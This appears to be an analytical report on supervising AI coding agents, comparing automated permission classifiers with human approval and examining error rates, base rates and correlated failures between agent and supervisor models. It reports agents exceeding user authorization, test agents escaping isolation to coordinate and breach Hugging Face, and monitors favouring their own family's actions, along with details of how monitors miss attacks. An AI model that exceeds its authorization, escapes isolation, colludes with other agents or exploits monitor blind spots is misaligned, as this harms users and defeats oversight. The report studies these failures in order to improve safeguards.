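Anthropic's other comparison used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action scored 7 or higher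 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but it isn't controlled. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they work on systems where mistakes are serious. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but without them the comparison only weakly supports auto mode.

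The experiment is the better evidence, but it supports only the claim that a supervising model catches far more of the obviously dangerous commands than people who click through prompts do. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

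### How fast agents can act

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in about five days. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack.

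Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from between 9 and 13 July, according to its own timeline as excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages one action every 22 seconds. Hugging Face says the attackers spent about two and a half days inside its systems, and if all the actions fell within that time, there was one every 12 seconds. Even at that rate, two people at a time, working in shifts, could have looked at every action if each review took 20 seconds.

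Looking at each action individually wouldn't have been enough to understand the attack, which hundreds of agents carried out through many short-lived environments. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's staff used language models to work through the log and finished in hours what would usually take days. METR's investigators also delegated much of their reading to AI agents, although they call those agents "often-unreliable".

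At an enforcement point, each action waits for a decision, so agents can't get ahead of the reviewer. Fast agents are a problem for people who read the logs afterwards, and each minute of waiting holds up more of their work. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in aerospace and defense, argues that human reviewers of fast agents become rubber stamps and should audit the agents' rules instead. He offers no data, and his plan for introducing new agents includes a stage in which people approve every recommendation.

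OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Its timeline suggests slow review was only part of the problem. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. A faster monitor would have helped only if it could stop the agents itself or get someone to take the warning seriously.

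The incident is also a poor guide to how often anything similar will happen in ordinary business use, such as updating sales records. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have. The incident does show how quickly a large group of agents can organize.

### Asking fewer and better questions

The best argument against replacing human reviewers comes from Anthropic's own data. Claude Code users reject only 3% of prompts about single actions but 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Evidently users read the request when it seems worth their time. A company could therefore ask the user to approve the plan once, tightly restrict what the agent can do while carrying it out, and interrupt the user only for the few actions that still need a decision.

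However, a user may reject a plan because it takes the wrong approach or is too long, not because it is dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons. Approving a plan also doesn't cover actions the agent adds later. The sales agent's plan might be only to collect one region's accounts and summarize them. If a customer's email prompts it to export the whole table halfway through, the employee has already approved the plan. A fixed rule, a sandbox or a supervisor then has to hold the agent to that plan.

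Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoices, which a conventional prompt doesn't reveal. The improved prompt shows the user's restriction again, along with the fact that the file comes from raw invoice rows and links to the records that support this.

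Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24.2% with the improved one. Most of the gain came from showing more information, since a plain log of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The difference between the log and the improved prompt could be due to chance. The improved prompt also lowered approval of harmless requests from 91.7% to 85.8%, and each decision took about twice as long. In ten minutes a day, an employee could answer about 36 conventional prompts or 18 improved ones, so a company using the improved prompt would need to send each employee fewer requests to stay within that time.

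*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models why sending fewer actions to a reviewer might be safer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, after which each request lowers the chance of catching the next one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer who can handle 25 requests before tiring, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no human study has yet measured how their detection rate declines. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers were very far from perfect.

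Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. One group of participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, yet participants approved 67% of the prompts about actions beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The "never" rules removed some prompts that wary participants would have refused, but counting each automatic block as a refusal still gives an approval rate of 58%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already been careful. A session of 18 actions gave participants little chance to tire, so the result is weak evidence about how someone who faces 200 prompts a day would behave.

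Fixed limits can make many access decisions unnecessary. If a company gives its sales agent a view of the database that contains only one region, the agent can't export the whole table, so nobody has to approve or refuse the export. But Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability, and Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users may respond to restrictions by switching to full access.

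A company could also slow its agents down. A customer export can usually wait an hour for a manager to read the request, but a programmer's agent loses most of its value if it stops every few minutes. Anthropic says business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. They chose the mode, so the figure may partly reflect how productive they already were, but it gives an idea of what companies think they would lose by slowing their agents down.

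Companies can also help reviewers stay alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and errors planted in the agent's work to check whether the reviewer notices. It also recommends that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from the approval. Coding tools do the opposite when they ask the developer who wants the task finished to approve the agent's actions.

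Few users have been able to choose this kind of review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users may barely control. A company therefore can't conclude from auto mode's advantage over ordinary prompts that it would also beat a well-designed human review.

### A trial that could decide

A company could compare the two remedies by assigning teams at random. All teams would work on their own projects, in sandboxes with the same tight restrictions. In one group, a supervising model would rule on each action that needs to leave the sandbox. In the other, people would rule on those actions, with prompts that show the consequences and perhaps a limit of ten questions a day. An outside researcher would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in about one of every several hundred requests. The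 trial would run for several months so that habits had time to form.

The trial would have to count the planted commands that got through, harmless actions blocked, hours spent on review, and work left unfinished. It should also record how many people turn their checks off, because even a good prompt doesn't help if users disable it. If the human group still caught most of the planted commands after several months, the company could leave decisions to people wherever a sandbox keeps the number of prompts low. If people caught only about 17% even with ten prompts a day, fatigue was not the main problem, and reducing the number of prompts wouldn't fix it.

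The limit of ten might be unreachable. If a sandbox strict enough to meet it blocks too much useful work, the company will need another way to choose which requests a person sees. Fixed rules could choose some of them, but a model would probably have to pick out requests like the sales agent's export.

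## How often the supervisor is wrong

A supervisor can allow a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Anthropic and OpenAI publish fairly low rates for both mistakes on their own tests. But low rates can add up to thousands of mistakes a day, and if few of the agents' actions are dangerous, most of a supervisor's blocks may be wrong even if it rarely blocks a harmless action.

### Error rates and the base rate

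Four fractions describe how well a supervisor does:

- miss rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions
- false-block rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions
- base rate = dangerous actions ÷ all actions
- precision = dangerous actions blocked ÷ all actions blocked

Many researchers report recall, the share of dangerous actions caught, instead of the miss rate. A recall of 90% means a miss rate of 10%.

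Precision is the chance that a given block was right, and it follows from the other three. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that the supervisor misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the same error rates auto mode had in Anthropic's launch tests. It then blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and misses 17. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks stop a dangerous action.

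The result changes a great deal with the base rate:

| Base rate | Dangerous actions a day | Missed | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,700 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 170 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 2 | about 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The number of wrong blocks barely changes, because nearly all actions in every row are harmless. The same supervisor could therefore seem accurate at one company and nearly always wrong at another.

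Whether a precision as low as 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a false block. In auto mode, Anthropic notes, a false block usually leads to a single retry. About 48 unnecessary retries for each danger stopped may be worthwhile if the danger was a deleted database. If a person had to review every block instead, at 20 seconds each, the company would need about 23 hours of review a day. About 98% of those requests would be harmless, so approval fatigue would be likely.

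A stricter supervisor would miss fewer dangerous actions but block far more harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's quick first stage on its own missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. If agents took a million actions a day and 1 in 10,000 were dangerous, it would miss about 7 a day instead of 17, and wrongly block about 85,000 instead of 4,000.

### What anyone knows about the base rate

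Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the closest public figure to a base rate for dangerous actions. It analyzed 998,481 actions by customers' agents and found that about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most such emails are presumably wanted, so the dangerous share should be much lower. If we guess that 1 in 100 irreversible actions went beyond what the user wanted, the base rate from irreversible actions alone would be about 1 in 12,500.

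The 0.8% figure is uncertain. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data by hand. The staff also couldn't tell which actions were simulated, and they had to judge each action in isolation, so they would miss a leak made up of ordinary-looking steps.

The share of sessions with a block doesn't show how often agents attempt something dangerous. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto about 10% of sessions include a block by auto mode, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But Gusto could see the same figure even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent.

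Test sets tend to hide this problem, because their makers include many dangerous cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for failed agent runs. In its test data, 144 of 165 runs had failed, so 97 to 99% of the detector's alarms were right. At a setting that caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of good runs, only 25% of alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% did.

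For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall. It instead reports how many attacks a monitor catches while flagging under 10% of harmless sessions, which makes monitors comparable on one test set. A 10% limit would be far too loose for a supervisor that rules on single actions. In the example, it would allow 100,000 false blocks a day.

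### Why the published miss rates can't be ranked

The developers' main figures for dangerous cases look like this side by side:

| Supervisor | Test cases | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 83% | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, before and after hardening | 88%, then 93% | 12%, then 7% |
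| Codex reviewer | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Codex reviewer | MonitoringBench (hard set), scored by whole session | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Codex reviewer | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The 52 real cases are the closest to ordinary work, but they are few. A 17% miss rate means auto mode allowed about nine of them. Even if the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the 1,000 synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it reflects only random variation among generated cases, and real leaks may not resemble them.

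Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. On that set, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

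The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the shared and the withheld attacks. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the hardened classifier, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases behind any of OpenAI's three figures, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. The 99.3% figure covers injections that try to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The score therefore depends partly on where the test's makers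 drew the line between harmful and acceptable.

OpenAI calculated the 96.1% figure by checking whether the reviewer would reject any action in a session. The reviewer could therefore get credit for rejecting a harmless early step, or for objecting after the data had left.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor setups to see how much timing matters. They credited a monitor only if its first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete. In one set of attacks, which split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 at telling attacks from harmless sessions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm at the right time.

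The false-block rates aren't measured on the same basis either. Anthropic's 0.4% for auto mode is a share of 10,000 actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and Anthropic doesn't say whether these included actions that skip the classifier. The Codex reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which is higher than auto mode's rate. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, it refused only 0.07%, which is lower than auto mode's rate, because most actions stayed in the sandbox.

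One evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, compared the two products directly. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex reviewer.

These figures measure the agent and its supervisor together. With permission checks off, attacks against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so the Codex reviewer seems to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore better evidence for the Codex reviewer's effectiveness than for auto mode's, although the Claude setup as a whole did better.

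The comparison has other limits. The attacks were tuned to an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a newer reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. Ten runs of one scenario also provide much less evidence than ten different scenarios. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported in August 2026 that an attack outside the 72 scenarios had succeeded against auto mode in most runs, though there were very few.

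### What outsiders found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a far worse figure for auto mode, which missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions in its test (95% confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues built 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts about running and maintaining software. The user's aim was always clear, but the prompt didn't settle what the agent should touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. They compared auto mode's treatment of 253 resulting actions with an answer key.

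Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload is fundamentally different. That seems right, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading what the user had agreed to, and these prompts were written to make that hard to judge. The 81% is a poor estimate for an average day, but a company whose employees write short, loose instructions should worry about it more than one whose employees spell out their limits. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so repeating the test could give a different result.

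*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported another outside test in October, using 682 programming tasks in which a naive attempt to do what the user asked would cause harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval system. Taken at face value, these figures mean that auto mode prevented about a quarter of the harm. They are shares of all tasks, not miss rates, because in most tasks the agent caused no harm even without supervision.

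That effect is modest, and it is an imperfect measure of Anthropic's product. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's rules and procedure with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own model. The agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, also came from another developer, and the unsupervised runs used different software around it. Each system attempted each task only once. Wu and colleagues were also promoting their own approval system, Caper, which performed best.

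Their second test shows why making a supervisor stricter may not help much. It uses 102 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair have the same request and command, but one is harmless, and in the other the program that the command starts also destroys a file. A supervisor that reads only the request and command can't tell them apart, so it tends to allow both or block both. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm.

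Wu and colleagues also gave their own approver the full dialogue, including what the agent had read. This made the approver more cautious. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. They then ran each command in an isolated environment first and showed the approver what the command had changed. With this better evidence, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%.

The method works only when the company can contain the command's effects and undo them. A trial run could show that the sales agent's file covers every region, but a trial that sent the file to a customer would leak it. Wu and colleagues disabled the network in their test environment and recorded attempts to connect. They didn't test attackers who know about the trial run and hide the harm until later.

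False alarms add up when a supervisor checks each action against many rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 models that return a probability for each rule instead of writing an answer. Beno works at Agent Approve, which is building a permission system on such models. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight leading models caught 85 to 90% of violations, with false-alarm rates of 1.2 to 2.7% per rule. But they checked every action against 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt it, so they interrupted 12 to 32% of harmless actions.

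Beno then added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. One model, Jev 1.14, interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions with the examples, down from 30.6%, and caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%. Only the wording of the rules had changed. An error rate measured with a vendor's default rules may therefore be of little use in predicting how the same supervisor will perform after a company rewrites them. The test set contained harmless actions designed to look dangerous, so ordinary work would probably cause fewer interruptions.

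### Who wrote the answer key

Each of these rates comes from comparing the supervisor's rulings with someone's list of correct rulings. If the list is wrong or incomplete, the rate will be unreliable.

OpenAI's 99.1% shows the problem most clearly, because it uses what users approved as the standard for usability. If Codex users click through prompts as readily as the testers in Anthropic's study did, some of their approvals were mistakes, and a reviewer that correctly refused those actions would score lower. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The figure is a useful measure of how seldom the reviewer gets in users' way, but it doesn't measure how many of its refusals were wrong.

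Anthropic's 52 cases have the opposite gap. They come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or it was flagged afterwards, so they can't include actions that nobody noticed. Suppose agents took 200 dangerous actions and people noticed 50. If the supervisor missed 17% of those 50 and half of the other 150, the measured miss rate would be 17%, but the true rate would be about 42%.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. In the tester study, auto mode blocked most of the commands that people had approved, so a model can catch some dangers that people overlook. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and the overlooked actions in real sessions may be subtler. A model may also overlook some of the same things that people do. The 52 cases can't settle this, and neither would more cases of the same kind.

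OpenAI admits a similar limit in its tests of a model that reviews code. The test set contains only problems that people had already found, so if the model reports a new one, someone has to check whether it is a real problem or a false alarm.

Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4%, or about 40 blocks in 10,000 actions, also depends on knowing which actions were harmless, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined this. If it assumed that its employees' ordinary traffic was safe, a few of the 40 blocks may have been correct. This would hardly change the false-block rate, but even one correct block in 10,000 actions would matter for an estimate of the base rate of harmful actions.

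Synthetic tests avoid the problem of unnoticed cases because their makers decide in advance which actions are dangerous, but the supervisor is then measured against the makers' judgement. In Beno's study, GPT-6 wrote the test actions and labelled them, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing GPT-6's labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels, which shows that they applied the rulebook in nearly the same way, but people at a given company might still label some actions differently.

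Claude also wrote the rule examples that produced the largest gains, using the same rulebook as the labellers. Beno acknowledges that these examples state boundaries that the labellers used but the short definitions left out. Part of the improvement therefore came from giving the tested models the criteria used to score them. Such examples are useful to a company that can write down exactly what it wants, but they help less with requests that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

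### Why the figures age

A miss rate applies only to the supervisor and agent that were tested. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model since it measured the 17%. OpenAI's figures come from GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and judging what the user intended. The published rates may therefore overstate how often current supervisors are wrong, but nobody can tell by how much without repeating the tests.

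The agent matters at least as much as the supervisor. With no approval system, 19.7% of the 682 tasks that Wu and colleagues used ended in harm when the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, and 52.7% did when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. None of the approval systems they tested made as much difference. A company may therefore change its base rate of harm more by replacing its agent's model than by buying a better supervisor.

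A new agent also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose an upgrade halves the 100 dangerous actions a day by removing the clumsy ones that the supervisor caught easily. If the supervisor misses 30% of the remaining 50, its miss rate has nearly doubled from 17%, but it misses 15 actions a day instead of 17. A company that looked only at the miss rate would think its protection had become much worse.

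### What a company can measure itself

A deploying company can't take its base rate from a vendor, and its agents, instructions and data usually differ from those in the tests. But it can use its own logs to count, for each kind of agent, how many actions the supervisor received, allowed, blocked and escalated. A combined figure could hide a sales agent's frequent failures among a much larger number of routine programming steps.

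False blocks are the easier mistake to measure, because every block leaves a record. At 20 seconds each, someone could check 200 random blocks in a little over an hour. The checker shouldn't be the employee whose task was interrupted, or the company will measure what users wanted, as OpenAI did. Tallam separates faults in the policy or its evaluation from refusals under a correct policy. If a badly written rule forbids every customer export, a supervisor that blocks a legitimate one has followed the policy, and retraining the supervisor wouldn't solve the problem.

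Tallam recommends keeping the share of actions that the supervisor escalates to people within a target range, rather than as low as possible. Too few escalations may let serious actions go ahead without review, while too many will exhaust the reviewers.

Dangerous actions that the reviewer misses are harder to detect than safe ones it wrongly blocks, because an employee complains when an export fails but may never learn that one leaked. OpenAI monitors approval and rejection rates, delays and user overrides in live use, but none of these would reveal a dangerous action that both the reviewer and the user accepted, so it also has people and AI systems attack the reviewer to look for weaknesses.

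Random audits of allowed actions find few misses when dangerous actions are rare. In the example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one allowed action in 59,000 is dangerous. An auditor would have to read for about 325 hours on average to find one, assuming they recognized it.

A company can learn more about misses by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions, such as an export of invented customers to an outside address that the company secretly controls. If it planted 500 of these and measured a miss rate of 17%, the interval would be about 14 to 21%, much narrower than the one for Anthropic's 52 cases. The result would still cover only the kinds of danger that someone thought to imitate. Some of the tests should be modeled on employees' own loosely worded requests, because auto mode did so badly on ambiguous prompts.

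The company should keep some of the planted cases private, so that neither the vendor nor the people who write the rules can tune the supervisor to them. It can rerun these cases whenever the agent, the supervisor's model or the rules change. Vendors may force such changes at short notice. One of the models in Beno's study was retired before the follow-up tests, and a company that relied on it would have had to test a replacement from the start.

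## When the supervisor and the agent make the same mistakes

When the sales agent requests an export of the customer table, its model has already treated the export as a sensible next step. The supervisor's second check helps only if it can detect a problem the agent missed. If both run on similar models, the wording that misled the agent may also mislead the supervisor. Adding a human reviewer or another vendor's supervisor doesn't guarantee a solution, because they may miss the same problems.

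### How much a second check removes

Suppose two supervisors judge every action and either can block it. A dangerous action then gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and their errors are independent, then

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂

If their errors are correlated, the formula gains a term:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two supervisors' misses. It is 0 if one supervisor is equally likely to miss an action whether or not the other missed it, and 1 if both miss exactly the same actions.

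Take the company whose supervisor misses 17 of 100 dangerous actions a day, and add a second supervisor with the same miss rate:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3 |
| 0.39 | about 8 |
| 0.56 | about 11 |
| 1 | 17 |

The two middle values come from the language model studies described below, which used tasks other than access decisions. At 0.39, the second supervisor catches about half of the dangerous actions the first missed, although it catches 83% of dangerous actions overall.

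Independence also increases the total number of false blocks. If two supervisors each wrongly block about 4,000 harmless actions a day and rarely block the same ones, the company gets nearly 8,000 false blocks a day.

To reflect any blind spots the supervisor and agent share, a published miss rate must be measured on dangerous actions the agent itself chose, rather than on synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. Shared blind spots could explain this difference, but the two sets also contain different kinds of danger.

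### A person behind the supervisor

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers makes it possible to check the overlap between a model and people. Anthropic published enough counts to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If a person had reviewed everything auto mode allowed and decided as the testers did, the misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110. If auto mode had reviewed everything the person allowed, the person's misses would have fallen from 910 to 110.

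The overlap between the testers' misses and auto mode's explains only part of this poor result. The two sets of misses have a correlation of only about 0.09, and if they had been independent, the testers would still have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands. Most of the failure comes from the testers' low catch rate overall.

This is arithmetic on Anthropic's counts, and nobody ran the two checks in sequence. A person who knew that a model had already screened the commands might check less carefully because they trusted it, or more carefully because they had fewer prompts to review. The testers' 5% also rests on only six of the 116 cases. Even if the cases were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11%. It is also unclear from the counts why the misses overlap. The model and the testers may share a blind spot, or the 116 commands may have looked more harmless than the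 rest.

Escalation wouldn't have rescued these commands, because a supervisor escalates only when it has doubts, and auto mode had allowed all 116.

### Models that err together

Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by the largest possible excess over chance. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

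Nine models then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the marked models' actual accuracy. One of the nine, a Qwen model, accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

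A judge that would have given the same wrong answer has no basis for marking that answer wrong. A supervisor has the same weakness if it would have misread "a summary of the accounts" in the same way as the agent.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. They didn't establish why, and they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the work an agent does.

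Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on that set and by nearly 7 on another. Accuracy mattered more on the first set, where an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by over 5 points.

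An access decision usually has only one wrong answer, so it is useful for a company to know whether two supervisors misjudge the same actions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlapped. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number would have been below one if their errors had been independent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The test is therefore a fairly good stand-in for deciding what a vague request permits, but a poor one for spotting a destructive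 command.

More recent models did worse on this measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies made no useful difference: when the researchers added three of Google's Gemini models, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among the Gemini models.

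The errors of leading models and small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07. This suggests pairing a strong supervisor with a weak but different one. By the formula, two leading models with error rates of 8% would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, while a leading model and a small one with an error rate of 34% would both be wrong in about 3.6%. But if the small model also misjudged a third of harmless actions, it would block far too many of them for a company to let it veto actions alone.

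### Leniency toward the same family

Besides missing the same errors as an agent, a supervisor might favor it because their models come from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. They compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, so that differences in quality between families wouldn't be mistaken for favoritism. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges.

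Familiarity seems to be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. This is an association, so it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Tests of whether leading models favor responses from their own family have had mixed results. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, found no material family preference in its Claude, Gemini and Llama judges after separating favoritism from general leniency. The Llama judge had seemed to favor its own family only because it rated all models leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large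 Language Models* (2026) found that some judges overrate their own output and others underrate it, so these biases cancel out in an average across judges.

The largest recent example comes from *K-Bench* (2026), which scores agents on real scientific requests. Relative to the other judges, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own work by 0.83 points and that of its sibling model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 1.10. The judges weren't told whose work they were scoring, but the results don't show whether Sol recognized a familiar style or assessed quality differently. In medical evaluations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

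These studies mostly concern written answers, and a short command has much less recognizable style than an essay. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to a supervisor's work by testing 10 models as monitors of code patches and computer actions. Models often rated an action as safer when asked about it in the conversation where they had just produced it than when shown the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a hidden instruction. Only telling a model that it had produced the action had little effect.

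A separate call with a fresh context therefore avoids much of this bias without a second vendor, and both auto mode and the Codex reviewer use separate calls. A separate call doesn't prevent mistakes that the model would make in any conversation. Some researchers fear that a model might deliberately protect another copy of itself, but the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured doesn't require that intent.

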